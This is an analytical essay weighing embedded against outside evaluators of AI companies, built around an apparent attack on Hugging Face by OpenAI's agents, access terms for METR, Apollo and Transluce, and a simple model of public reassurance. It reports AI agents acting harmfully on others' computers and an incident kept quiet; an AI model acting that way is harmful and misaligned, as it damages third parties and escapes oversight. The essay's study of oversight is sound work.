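Placing evaluators inside a company probably improves their scrutiny but also makes them more dependent on the company. The evidence for better scrutiny is fairly strong. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's internal records, and Apollo Research argued that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. But the investigators arrived after the attack, so their success is evidence that inside access helps explain a failure and doesn't show that such access would have prevented the attack. The pilots are too new to settle the question.

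The terms make assessors depend on OpenAI. An ordinary tester needs OpenAI's permission to start, and may need it again to publish. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff and any additional records they see. Apollo needs approval for many conversations and confirmation of what it hears in them. Each condition is defensible, but together they give OpenAI many small opportunities to influence the result without asking an assessor to change a conclusion. Working under these conditions for months may also make assessors more sympathetic to the people who impose them. But friendly relations could also help the assessment, if employees tell an assessor they know things they would not tell a stranger.

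In the simple model, a weak test with d at 0.3 and p at 0.5 lowered the public's estimate of a hazard from 10% to 8.6%. If an embedded assessor raises d to 0.9 but restrictions lower p to 0.2, the estimate after no bad news is 8.4%, nearly the same. But if OpenAI fixes half of the hazards found, the weak test removes 15% of hazards and the embedded assessment removes 45%. The company's models would be much safer, but the assessor's silence would give the public hardly any more reason to believe that. The public could be reassured by the fixes only if OpenAI disclosed how many findings it had acted on.

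Investigators who work outside a company also find things. According to Koch, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until external investigators discovered it. Outside investigators don't need a company's approval to speak, and they can look at whatever its agents did on other people's computers. They can't see the training records, so embedded and outside work complement each other. Transluce agrees, writing that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight, and it plans to continue its public investigations.

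A reader of METR's Hugging Face report praised the investigators but complained that OpenAI had gained the publicity of an independent investigation while keeping control over future access. The reader asked for a neutral body with access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Such a body would have the advantages of close access without having to worry about being invited back. Until one exists, an embedded assessor's best protection is to publish each refusal and each unanswered request, because a company that wants credit for giving access will find it awkward to explain what it withheld.
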